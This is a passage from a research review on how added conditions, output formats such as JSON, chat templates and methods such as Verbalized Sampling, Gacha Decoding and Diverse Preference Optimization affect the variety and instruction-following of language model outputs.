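RL-Zero-IF was rewarded only for following instructions, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of compliance. Its compliant answers on IFEval varied more than the base model's (0.371 compared with 0.333). But its stories were hardly better, so the result cannot show whether answers would stay as varied if compliance and writing quality improved together.

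## Do added conditions and required formats narrow what models write?

Adding conditions to a story prompt does not reliably make the stories more alike. Requiring a format often does narrow the answers, even when it rules none of them out. A condition necessarily reduces the possible variety only if it excludes some answers. For example, any tree's name can be written in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, so if models name fewer different trees in JSON, the cause must be how they respond to the format.

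### Up to 39 conditions on one story

Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *CS4*, had GPT-4 produce 39 conditions for each of 100 story requests, then gave models the first 7, 15, 23 or 31 conditions, or all 39. GPT-4 invented the conditions for half of the requests, and for each of the others it extracted them from a story written by a person, so at least one story could meet them all. The conditions for one story, about an ageing couple, include a small coastal town, a career in science for one character and in the arts for the other, a scene in a local café and a 40th anniversary.

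GPT-4 first wrote a base story without seeing the conditions, and each model then revised it to meet them in about 500 words. This made the stories easier to compare and discouraged models from copying out the conditions with a few words between them. The six models, all with about 7 billion parameters, were Llama 2, Gemma, Mistral and three stages of OLMo. GPT-3.5 judged whether each story met each condition.

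Stories met a smaller share of their conditions as the number of conditions grew. From 7 to 39 conditions, that share fell by about 35% for Llama 2 and 20% for Gemma. Models also differed in whether compliance or coherence fell first. From 7 to 23 conditions, Llama 2's stories stayed about as coherent, but the share of conditions they met fell by 25%.

Variety hardly changed overall. Atmakuru and colleagues measured it partly by self-perplexity, which is how uncertain a model was about the tokens of its own story. A value of 3.7 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens. They also used the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, calculated from three stories per prompt. They note two exceptions: Llama 2's vocabulary became less varied as the lists grew, and OLMo's final version had slightly lower self-perplexity.

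They suggest that two opposing effects roughly cancelled out. With more conditions, a model has fewer relevant training examples, which leaves it fewer options for the next word. But a model that can't meet every condition can meet different subsets of them, and the number of possible subsets grows quickly as conditions are added. There are 21 ways to meet exactly five of seven conditions and about 69 billion ways to meet exactly 20 of 39.

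The experiment did not measure the two effects separately. If the second effect is real, some of the variety came from failures to meet the conditions. The variety scores cover all the stories, whether or not they met the conditions, so they don't show that models can meet 39 conditions in as many ways as they can meet seven.

The measures may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. On the conditions taken from human stories, self-perplexity was 3.67 for OLMo's base model, 3.62 after SFT and 3.60 for the final version. Self-perplexity describes the choice of each token, not the difference between whole stories, so it may miss the losses that other studies found between the same stages of other OLMo models. Starting every revision from the same base story, and so the same plot, could also hide those losses.

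Preference training helped much less when there were many conditions. Atmakuru and colleagues multiply a story's coherence score by the share of conditions it meets. On the conditions taken from human stories, preference training raised this product from about 0.55 to 0.71 with seven conditions, but only from 0.33 to 0.37 with 39. They hypothesize that preference training teaches a model to select good stories from those it has seen, which helps little when hardly any of those stories meet the conditions. The preference-trained version also wrote much longer stories than the SFT version, with medians of 843 and 572 words, so part of its advantage came from exceeding the length limit.

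More detail in a prompt can make stories less alike. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compares novel openings written from a one-line request for a literary first chapter with openings written from a longer prompt that added an author's persona, genre expectations and a way of planning the chapter. Simple biographical context lowered the average cosine similarity between chapters by more than 0.1. According to the paper, the short request produces the model's default kind of literary chapter, and the added detail moves the model away from that default. If the biography changes from chapter to chapter, some of the added variety comes from differences between the prompts.

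Conditions that differ from one request to the next can make outputs more varied. In Ordered CommonGen, for example, each new word order called for a new sentence. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that assigning design constraints at random made a set of product ideas more varied. Repeating one fixed constraint would not have the same effect.

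### Conditions that arrive one at a time

Writers often add conditions as a story develops instead of listing them all at the start. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes a difference. In one of its 160 tasks, an android on a spaceship believes she is the last human alive. The story must address her as "you", include the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that a broken memory chip causes her belief, and end with a hidden room full of sleeping children. Six open models received either the whole instruction at once or the same requirements spread over five to nine messages. In the second case, they wrote a new draft after each message, and only the last draft counted.

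Spreading out the requirements lowered compliance from 0.852 to 0.742 and the score for structure and coherence from 3.23 to 2.76 out of 5. Both fell in all six models, but by different amounts. The researchers also calculated a combined score by rescaling the structure score to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying it by compliance. Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its combined score, while Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%.

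Broken conditions do not explain all of the damage to structure. In the 180 of 960 pairs where both stories had equal compliance, the story written in stages still scored 0.24 points lower for structure. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model with an existing draft patches each new requirement into it, when replanning the whole story would work better. Three people who rated 50 of the pairs found a similar loss of structure, of 0.53 points, but their individual ratings agreed only weakly, with a reliability of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

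In both versions, the finished story had to meet the same conditions, so a smaller set of valid stories cannot account for the difference. The experiment does not show whether variety changed, because each model wrote only one story per task and method. The automated judges rated the stories written in stages as slightly more original (2.53 compared with 2.45), while the human raters tended to rate them as less original. Since failures can raise variety scores, the same list of conditions could produce different scores depending on how the user delivers it in a conversation.

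### The same question in JSON

Software usually needs a model's answer in a fixed format so that another program can read it. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) tests whether asking for such a format changes the answer. Thirty of the 31 prompts ask the model to name something, such as a tree, a cheese or an emotion, and the last asks for any word. The plain chat version of each prompt ends by asking for one word only, while the JSON version asks for JSON with the word in a labelled field. Each of the 44 models answered every version four times, at a requested temperature of 1.0.

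The main score is answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unusual a model's answer is among the answers of the other models:

surprisal of answer a = −log₂(share of the other 43 models' answers that are a)

If half of the other answers are "oak", "oak" scores 1 bit. Parikh adds one to each count so that an answer nobody else gives gets a high but finite score. A model's overall score is the average over its valid answers. The method matches words exactly, so it needs no embeddings or judge. It compares JSON answers only with other JSON answers.

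The average was 1.80 bits in chat and 1.58 in JSON, which means the typical answer matched about 29% of the other models' answers in chat and about 33% in JSON. The change was larger when models could pick any word. "Serendipity" rose from 41% of answers to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

The most distinctive models accounted for much of the change. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, while Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already conventional, fell by only 0.05. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average on repeated measurement, but Parikh calculates that this would explain only 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's drop. Six models individually showed statistically significant changes, all towards more conventional answers.

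Asking for JSON mostly made the most common chat answers even more common. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and the other three had only weak favourites in chat. One of those three was insects, where the top answer changed from "ant" in chat (43% of answers) to "butterfly" in JSON (60%).

Despite the paper's title, little of this was a loss of variety within a single model's answers. In four draws, a model gave an average of about 1.7 different answers in chat and 1.6 in JSON. Mostly, different models converged on the same answers in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, named a mango in all 20 of its chat answers and an apple in all 20 of its JSON answers, where apple was the common answer across models. JSON would therefore reduce the variety of fruits for someone who collected answers from many models, but not for someone who used only Terra.

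The format could also make a model repeat a new answer. Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" as a colour in chat but always chose it in JSON. Parikh retested 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given an unusual answer in chat. Using JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of these cases, and in 29% the model reverted to the most common answer overall. So a request for JSON can change the content of an answer as well as its format.

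### Some formats narrow answers and others do not

Parikh repeated the test with three other data formats (XML, YAML and CSV) and with an answer in square brackets. The changes in surprisal below are relative to chat. The last column is the number of different answers divided by the number of draws, so four identical answers would score 0.25.

| Format | Change in surprisal | "Serendipity" when picking any word | Different answers per draw |
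|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% | 0.42 |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% | 0.39 |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% | 0.40 |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | 65% | 0.42 |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | 52% | 0.43 |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% | 0.43 |

The falls for JSON and XML and the rise for square brackets were statistically significant, but the changes for YAML and CSV were not. Parikh has no firm explanation for the rise but speculates that brackets resemble a fill-in-the-blank game and invite a more playful answer.

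The surprisal figures include only models that produced the format correctly at least 90% of the time, because failures to produce it would otherwise have looked like originality. Granite and MythoMax wrote valid CSV in only about 1% of their replies, and Granite's score appeared to rise by 1.49 bits as a result. The 34 models that could produce all five formats showed the same pattern as the larger groups, with surprisal falling by 0.27 bits for JSON and 0.26 for XML.

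Even with perfect compliance, a higher surprisal score doesn't always mean a model has changed its answers. Llama 4 Maverick's surprisal rose by 0.56 bits when it answered in JSON, although its most common answer changed in only 7 of the 31 categories. The other models had converged on more common answers, so Maverick's looked rarer.

Every fruit, tree or cheese that fits in one word of chat also fits in JSON, and the chat prompt already limited the answer to one word, so a smaller set of valid answers can't explain these results. Parikh favors training as the explanation, because developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when they use tools, whereas models mostly only read YAML and CSV. Pretraining may also contribute, since all four data formats made "serendipity" more common. Nobody can tell the two causes apart using only the answers, and Parikh tried only one wording for each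 format.

Asking for JSON in the prompt accounted for nearly all of the narrowing, and enforcing the format added little. Some providers can enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. For the 36 models with this option, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON, and 1.53 when the provider also enforced it.

These results concern one-word answers. A model writing a story inside a JSON field makes many more choices after the format has had its first effect, so the loss of variety could shrink or grow as the story continues.

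### Chat templates and story completion

Most assistants also receive their input in a chat template that the user never sees, which adds markers around each message to show who is speaking and where the assistant should begin. Peeperkorn and colleagues found less variety in chat format than in plain text, even though the template sets no condition on the story and so cannot reduce the number of valid endings.

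Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* with five small assistants and nine tasks, including three kinds of story completion. For each story prompt, each model wrote ten completions with its template and ten from the bare instruction. The table gives the average embedding distance for two sets of prompts, ROCStories (short everyday stories) and WritingPrompts.

| Model | ROCStories, template | ROCStories, bare | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, bare |
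|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.385 | 0.328 | 0.420 |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 0.392 | 0.555 | 0.524 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.176 | 0.374 | 0.313 | 0.429 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.482 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.260 | 0.372 | 0.355 | 0.456 |

Variety was higher without the template in all 15 story comparisons and in 41 of the 45 comparisons overall. It roughly doubled on ROCStories for three of the five models.

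The exact markers matter less than the layout of a conversation. Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones, then with plain labels for the user and the assistant. Variety recovered somewhat, but even with plain labels it stayed well below the level of the bare instruction. The template also lowered the entropy of the next token from early in the answer, which suggests that the model settles on a direction sooner. Asking for creativity did little to restore variety. In one test with a smaller Llama model, the request raised the distance on ROCStories from 0.199 to 0.226, while dropping the template raised it to 0.377.

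But these assistants had learned to follow instructions inside a template, so a bare prompt may also make them worse at the task. To measure this effect, Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same examples with and without templates. IFEval scores in the next table use the loose check.

| Training and prompting | IFEval | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and prompted with a template | 30.9% | 0.365 | 0.425 |
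| Same model, bare prompt | 16.5% | 0.474 | 0.551 |
| Trained and prompted without a template | 31.4% | 0.398 | 0.526 |
| Templates picked at random from a pool | 53.4% | 0.367 | 0.430 |

Dropping the template only when prompting cut compliance nearly in half, to slightly below the base model's 18.0%. The larger distances in that row may therefore include stories that went off topic or ignored the request. The comparison of the five assistants has the same problem, since none of the distances exclude poor answers. On a set of general questions, a reward model also gave higher scores to the answers written with a template.

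The other rows are better evidence about the claimed trade-off. The model never given a template followed instructions as well as the one always given a template, and its stories varied more, especially on WritingPrompts. Compared with using a single template, picking templates at random raised compliance by more than 20 points and barely changed the variety of stories. So in this model, a given level of compliance did not bring a fixed loss of variety. These results come from one small model with modest compliance, though, and it isn't clear why mixing templates helped so much.

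### A ban on colons

Format rules can also narrow lists of ideas. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* gave 12 models ten different prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. The least varied ideas came from a prompt that banned titles and colons. Models left colons out of 99.99% of the ideas, but the share of unique ideas was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the basic prompt. More than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas appeared, such as building a miniature greenhouse. Average originality was about the same, at 3.51 compared with 3.49 out of 5.

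The paper argues that by limiting how models could phrase an idea, the rule also limited which ideas they had. No use for a bottle requires a colon, so the rule excluded no ideas, only some ways of writing them. The uniqueness score counts ideas as different unless their wording matches exactly, apart from minor details such as capital letters. Two identical descriptions of a greenhouse count as different ideas if their titles differ, but as duplicates once the titles are removed. Some of the 5.9 points may therefore reflect the loss of titles rather than a narrower range of ideas.

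GPT 5.1's share of all the ideas also fell, from 31% under the basic prompt to 23% under the ban on colons, according to the average list lengths in the paper. Because GPT 5.1 almost never repeated itself, its smaller share would lower the overall uniqueness score even if every model repeated itself as often as before. The paper's separate measure of semantic diversity was also lowest under the ban, so the ideas themselves probably narrowed somewhat. The experiment can't show the effect of JSON, because all ten prompts asked for it, including the basic one.

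### Requests that change content and format together

A single request often adds both kinds of condition. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) had current models generate whole training datasets from short descriptions, then added requirements such as a tone or an output format. Variety fell by 15% to 22% for every provider they tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

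Their examples show why one cause can't explain the whole drop. In one request, general questions about African research, literature and history became conversations between a teacher and a student about an exam. That rules out most of the original material, so we should expect some loss of variety. In another, legal questions had to offer four choices, and the answer had to be a single letter. A model can still ask about any area of law, but all the entries will share a layout, which may bring their embeddings closer together. A third request turned Serbian car advertisements into summaries paired with JSON records, a format that still lets the model write about any car.

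The researchers report that Adaption's system for generating such data kept its variety when they added the same requirements. If that is right, the requests still left room for varied data, and the other models' loss of variety was avoidable. However, the researchers work for Adaption, which sells the system and has an obvious interest in this result. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

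## Can instruction-following be used to produce variety?

Instruction-following can produce variety if something other than the model supplies the variation and the model is capable enough to act on it. Current models write far more varied text when a program picks at random among options a model has listed than they do under repeated sampling, and models that follow instructions better gain more. Just asking a model to be different works less well, especially for stories, and often produces new wording for a familiar idea.

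Varying the request turns a demand for variety within one instruction into a demand for variety across several, where compliance helps.

### Several answers in one reply

List prompting asks for several outputs in a single reply, such as eight stories. The model writes the eighth story with the first seven in its context, so avoiding repetition becomes part of following the instruction. But a second request starts afresh and may produce much the same list.

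Zhang and colleagues designed a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling to avoid typicality bias, the preference for familiar text that they blame for diversity collapse. Their prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability, drawn either from the full range of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. So a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but when the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a range of jokes similar to the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

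In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for stories that open with "Without a goodbye." When the model was prompted directly, a woman called Elara vanished from the bed she shared with Liam in all three stories the paper prints. With Verbalized Sampling, one story is about a friend who emails that he is moving to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

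Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. People also saw more variety, but only modestly more in stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories at 2.74 under direct prompting, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with a list with probabilities. For jokes the ratings were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of the increase came from asking for a list.

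Results with Verbalized Sampling also suggest that much of the variety a model seems to lose in post-training can be recovered by changing the prompt. On poems, the base model behind Tülu 3 70B had an embedding distance of 45.4%. After DPO, the distance was 10.8% when the model was asked directly for one poem, but about 30% with Verbalized Sampling.

It is less clear that the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts for a plain list and a list with probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% with a plain list and 93.8% with probabilities. Those answers were short, and the human ratings suggest that probabilities help more with stories.

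The added variety made synthetic training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on each set. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on questions from direct prompts, 34.3% with questions from list prompts and 36.1% with questions from Verbalized Sampling.

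### Personas and random strings

Another approach, persona prompting, changes the prompt before the model sees it. A program draws a persona at random and asks the model to answer as that person would. The persona acts as the story's author and need not appear in it. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas made wording more varied, but that coarse ones worked as well as detailed ones. The distance between personas seems to matter more than their detail. Moon and colleagues got more varied answers from widely separated personas than from random ones. They choose a set of five by making the smallest distance between any two as large as possible. They also generate new personas, because a fixed pool limits how far apart the five can be.

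*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model produce its own random input by writing a string of arbitrary characters, which it then uses to make its choices. To pick one of four options, the model might write "k7Q", add up the characters' standard numerical codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243), divide by four and take the option that matches the remainder, 3.

Models are biased when asked to pick at random, but biases in the individual characters tend to cancel out when their codes are added together. If each character independently had an even code 70% of the time, the sum of ten codes would be even 50.005% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind. Their second bound, for a different way of processing the string, allows each character to depend on those before it. When DeepSeek-R1 had to choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, the method cut the mismatch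 with those proportions by 98%, to about the level of an ordinary random number generator.

Using a random string to choose heads or tails is much easier than using one to write a story. On the prompts that NoveltyBench's developers wrote or selected themselves, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.70 different answers out of eight when only asked for diversity and 6.19 when it used a random string. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 without a string gave 5.57. The higher temperature scored slightly better than the string on utility, which also accounts for quality, at 6.03 against 5.92. For creative requests, the model tended to write a template and use the string to fill in each part separately. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often could not carry out the procedure, and a model that used only the first character of its string kept that character's bias.

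### Planning a story with dice

Gacha Decoding, which Geng and colleagues released in October 2026, puts lists and outside randomness together. They named it after Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. Their example is a request for a story about a dog, which would go as follows:

1. The model names up to four decisions that will shape the story, such as where it takes place, what role the dog has and who tells it. It may not reopen anything the request has settled, and decisions that depend least on the others come first.
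2. The model lists at least 32 possible settings, among them modern suburbia and historical Japan. A random number generator outside the model picks one, with equal chances for all. Suppose it picks Japan.
3. The model learns of the choice and lists roles for the dog that are consistent with it. The dog might now guard a temple or travel with a merchant. The generator picks again, and the remaining decisions follow in the same way.
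4. The model lists eight overall approaches that suit all the choices so far, and the generator picks one.
5. In a fresh conversation, the model receives the original request with all the choices and writes the story.

With 32 options at each of four steps and eight at the end, one set of decisions allows about 8.4 million combinations, or 23 bits of randomness. None of that randomness has to come from the model's token probabilities. Many combinations will lead to similar stories, so the number of distinctly different stories is far smaller.

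Geng and colleagues compared this with the simpler methods on open-ended chat requests and on 50 requests for fiction from real conversations. They counted only outputs whose quality was at least 95% of the same model's average from direct sampling on the same prompt. For example, if a model's directly sampled stories averaged 16 out of 20 on a prompt, only stories that scored at least 15.2 passed. Chat answers were rated only as valid or invalid. The table gives the Vendi score of the passing outputs, and the share that passed, for 256 outputs per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8.

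| Method | Chat, variety | Chat, passed | Stories, variety | Stories, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5% | 11.84 | 97.8% |
| List | 7.87 | 88.7% | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Persona | 5.54 | 93.8% | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 95.4% | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Random string | 2.89 | 97.7% | 6.14 | 97.0% |
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 94.8% | 5.53 | 79.5% |

Gacha's chat answers were 7.1 times as varied as those from direct sampling. Its stories were 2.1 times as varied, partly because direct sampling already scored higher on stories than on chat. Lists came second on chat but did little better than direct sampling on stories. Their stories scored 9.67 before the gate, but a model writes worse stories when it has to fit eight into one reply, and the average rating fell from 15.2 to 11.8 out of 20.

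The random-string method may work better than Geng and colleagues' result suggests. They supplied the string themselves, but Misaki and Akiba found that a model did better when it generated its own, at least for choices with unequal probabilities.

The story scores also depend on prompts that named the features being measured. A judge model described each story by eight attributes, such as genre, setting, narrator and premise, and the researchers averaged the Vendi scores for the eight. Every method's prompt listed those attributes and asked for variation in them. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how well each method varies stories in other ways.

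In one example, Opus 4.8 was asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment. It wrote second-person stories with Gacha but not with any other method in 256 attempts. Yet the three openings the paper prints, from direct sampling, Verbalized Sampling and Gacha, all involve a newcomer and a bargain flat.

### Why the model should not roll the dice

To find out which parts of the method matter, Geng and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the scores for Opus 4.8 with 128 outputs per prompt:

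| Version | Chat | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 |
| The model picks from its own list | 5.34 | 6.75 |
| The model names one option without listing any | 5.73 | 7.50 |
| The generator picks from a list of complete plans | 7.61 | 8.20 |
| Each decision ignores the earlier ones | 7.96 | 8.40 |

Letting the model pick from the list, instead of an outside generator, halved the variety of its chat answers, even though the list was of the same kind and the model was told to choose at random. Its picks clustered around the middle of the list. Listing options without an outside generator produced no more variety than not listing them. As in the test with US states, a model can name the options and still use them in the wrong proportions.

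Making the decisions in order helps because each choice brings up options that the model would not have listed otherwise. A story set in ancient Rome can be about gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate, and neither is likely to appear in a list of plots made before the setting was chosen.

Sampling tokens more randomly does not have the same effect. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, sampling from the ten most likely tokens at a temperature of 3 raised variety on chat only from 2.41 to 3.28, and lowered it on stories from 5.25 to 3.07. When sampling from the twenty most likely tokens at a temperature of 5, hardly any stories passed the gate.

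The opposite test removed token randomness. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Gacha's score with GPT-OSS fell only from 10.08 to 9.62 on chat and from 9.44 to 9.20 on stories. The score for lists fell from 7.62 to 4.71 on chat, because lists written without random draws are much alike. On stories it fell almost to zero, and the model often wrote nonsense. Persona prompting's score barely fell, since its variation also comes from outside token sampling.

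### Better instruction followers, more variety

If the variety comes from following instructions, models that follow instructions better should produce more of it. Geng and colleagues tested this on five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, ranked by their scores on IFBench, the test of how well models follow unfamiliar conditions.

Under direct sampling, models with higher IFBench scores gave less varied chat answers and wrote image descriptions that led to less varied pictures when given to an image generator. On stories, quality-gated variety rose, but only because better models had more stories that passed the gate. Before the gate, story variety was flat, at 5.85 for the weakest model and 5.79 for the strongest. Gacha was the only method under which variety rose consistently with IFBench scores in all three areas, both before and after the gate.

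The same five models therefore provide evidence for both sides of the argument. The more compliant models repeated themselves at least as much as the others when given one instruction many times, but produced more variety when given many different instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compliance itself reduces the range of text a model can produce.

However, the five models are a small sample from one family, and they differ in more than compliance. Larger models have also learned more settings and plots to list, which could explain part of the rise. Stronger models also benefited more from Verbalized Sampling. In tests on 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from it as their smaller versions.

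### When asking for difference barely helps

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* includes a discouraging test. The models in each group, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, took turns writing a story for the same prompt. Each model saw all the group's earlier stories and had to write one as different from them as possible. A small model trained to make the study's three-story comparisons then compared the results. It agreed with human annotators 77% of the time.

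Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but most were still more similar to each other than to other models' stories. The models' stories as a whole also stayed much closer to each other than to human ones.

Comparisons of this kind can miss a general gain in variety. If the distances between all the models' stories doubled, the closer of two would still be the closer. That does not explain why human stories so rarely won, since the human stories had not changed. Seeing earlier answers helped much more on NoveltyBench, but most of those answers were much shorter than a story. The effect is probably weak because the instruction specifies only what to avoid. The model still has to choose what to write instead, and when Opus 4.8 made that choice itself, it kept returning to the same part of its list.

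Changing the sampling settings did not help much either. For the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, its own story was the closer one 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% of the time at 1.0. Temperature hardly affected the DPO and RL versions, and top-p had no consistent effect on any version.

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, examined what the added variety consists of. They had models write mathematics problems for 20 teaching units and comments on students' essays. After removing unacceptable outputs, they compared the rest with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by experienced teachers. Besides direct prompting, they tried Verbalized Sampling and a prompt that asks for 20 responses with "diverse instructional values".

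For the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these prompts cut Self-BLEU by 33.6% and embedding similarity by 28.0%. Tan and colleagues report that the outputs were still 66.2% and 27.3% more uniform than the human material on the two measures, but the scores in their table give smaller gaps of about 30% and 14%. On mathematics problems, Gemini's embedding similarity was 0.342 with either prompt, slightly below the human score of 0.347.

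The kinds of work the problems set are stronger evidence of narrowness. Across the models, 81% of directly prompted problems required students to compute something. Diversity prompts lowered that to 64%, still above the curriculum's 49%. Problems that require students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained almost as rare as before. Much of the new variety was superficial. When Tan and colleagues replaced names and numbers with placeholders, between 25% and 51% of the leading models' improvement in Self-BLEU on mathematics disappeared. A set of problems can therefore reach the human level on an embedding score and still consist mostly of calculations.

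Diversity prompts helped the four open models less. The prompts had no significant effect on Self-BLEU, and some of the models made more mistakes. With Verbalized Sampling, the share of Qwen 3.6 27B's essay comments that were accurate fell from 88% to 75%. Fine-tuning two small models on the human examples lowered their Self-BLEU by 12.6% on average, but only 75% of their essay comments were accurate, and calculation and construction tasks still dominated.

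Neither prompt in this study specified the kind of problem. A program could pick an instruction at random, such as "analyse a mistake" or "match a graph to an equation", in the curriculum's proportions, and give it to the model. The Gacha results suggest that a capable model would comply, but Tan and colleagues did not test this method.

### What it costs

Gacha needs about seven model calls per story: one to name the decisions, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. The model lists at least 136 options and uses five. Geng and colleagues compare methods by the number of outputs, which leaves out this extra computation.

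For chat, lists need far fewer calls than Gacha to reach a similar gated score. GPT-OSS scored 10.27 with 512 listed answers, which takes 16 calls at 32 answers each. Gacha scored 10.08 with 128 answers, which takes about 900 calls. Each list call is longer because it writes 32 full answers, but the extra length is unlikely to offset the difference in the number of calls.

For stories, lists fail the quality gate too often to compete, and the alternative that needs fewer calls than Gacha is persona prompting. With GPT-OSS, 512 persona stories scored 8.95 using one call each, while 128 Gacha stories scored 9.44 using about 900 calls in total. Someone who reads every story will prefer the smaller set, though the number of stories may not matter to someone generating training data. Direct sampling isn't worthwhile at any number of calls, because extra samples add so little. Going from 128 chat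 answers to 512 raised its score only from 2.41 to 2.62.

### Whether the choices suit the request

The final Gacha prompt includes an instruction to "sacrifice the choice, not the request" if the two conflict. Even so, Gacha produced more invalid answers on chat than direct sampling did: 20% versus 5% for Opus 4.8, 10% versus 2% for GPT-5.5, and 36% versus 8% for GPT-OSS. Some of these answers probably broke an explicit constraint, which the judge treated as binding, but incoherent or incomplete answers failed too. The gate removes invalid answers from the variety score, but a user without a judge would still receive them.

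Gacha's compliance on stories is unknown. Its results look better there, with 98% of the stories by Opus passing, but none of the ten criteria covers whether a story did what the user requested. The criteria cover qualities such as imagery, characters and elegant prose, and the first rewards surprise, which may favour a method that picks unusual premises.

A choice can also satisfy the request and still be unwelcome. The generator gives a strange setting the same chance as an obvious one, so a parent who asks for a story about a girl who likes to run might get one involving a senate conspiracy. A developer could weight the options to avoid this, but the stories would then be somewhat less varied.

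Most of the story requests in the test were as loose as that one. A request for a ten-word ending to Cindy's story in which her crops do well leaves much less to decide, and each random choice is more likely to contradict a condition.

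## Can training or decoding restore variety without losing compliance?

Several methods restore much of the variety that post-training removes, but their developers seldom check whether the model still follows instructions. The clearest success is on one narrow task, where a model learned to write valid JSON almost every time while giving far more varied answers. For most of the other methods, developers report a quality score instead, and quality can rise while compliance falls.

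These methods, unlike Gacha Decoding and other prompting methods, change the probabilities from which the model draws its text. Most need access to the model's weights, so nearly all the experiments used open models, released in 2025 or earlier.

### Picking rare answers as winners

DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one, so the same kind of answer can win every time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's training procedure and change only the choice of pairs. For each prompt:

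1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group and those near the bottom form another. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and the cutoff is 30%, the top group starts at 0.17 and the bottom group ends at 0.13.
3. The rarest answer in the top group becomes the winner, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the loser.

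An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are uncommon in the pool, or if a language-model judge picks it as the most unusual.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person and give a first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, with nothing else in the answer, which a program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from each version of the model and counted the different names, cities and occupations among the valid ones. The last column below multiplies the average share of different values by the number of valid answers.

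| Version | Valid JSON | Different values, as a share of valid answers | Different values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO on a fixed pool of answers | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,030 |
| DPO on fresh answers during training | 99.99% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| Rare winners, fresh answers | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 100% | 1.2% | about 120 |

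The shares of valid answers that were distinct overstate the untrained model's variety, because repeats build up as the number of valid answers grows and it gave fewer than half as many. Allowing for that, DPO on a fixed pool more than doubled compliance with little loss of variety. Repeating the process on fresh answers made the model's output less varied, since each round trained it on answers that had already lost some variety.

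Lanchantin and colleagues improved both compliance and variety by training a model to prefer rarer valid answers. All valid answers had the same reward in this task, so the researchers paired valid answers that differed only in how common they were. They also paired valid answers with invalid ones, so the model could learn compliance from these pairs and variety from the first set. But they used the same prompt for training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the model still followed other instructions as well as before.

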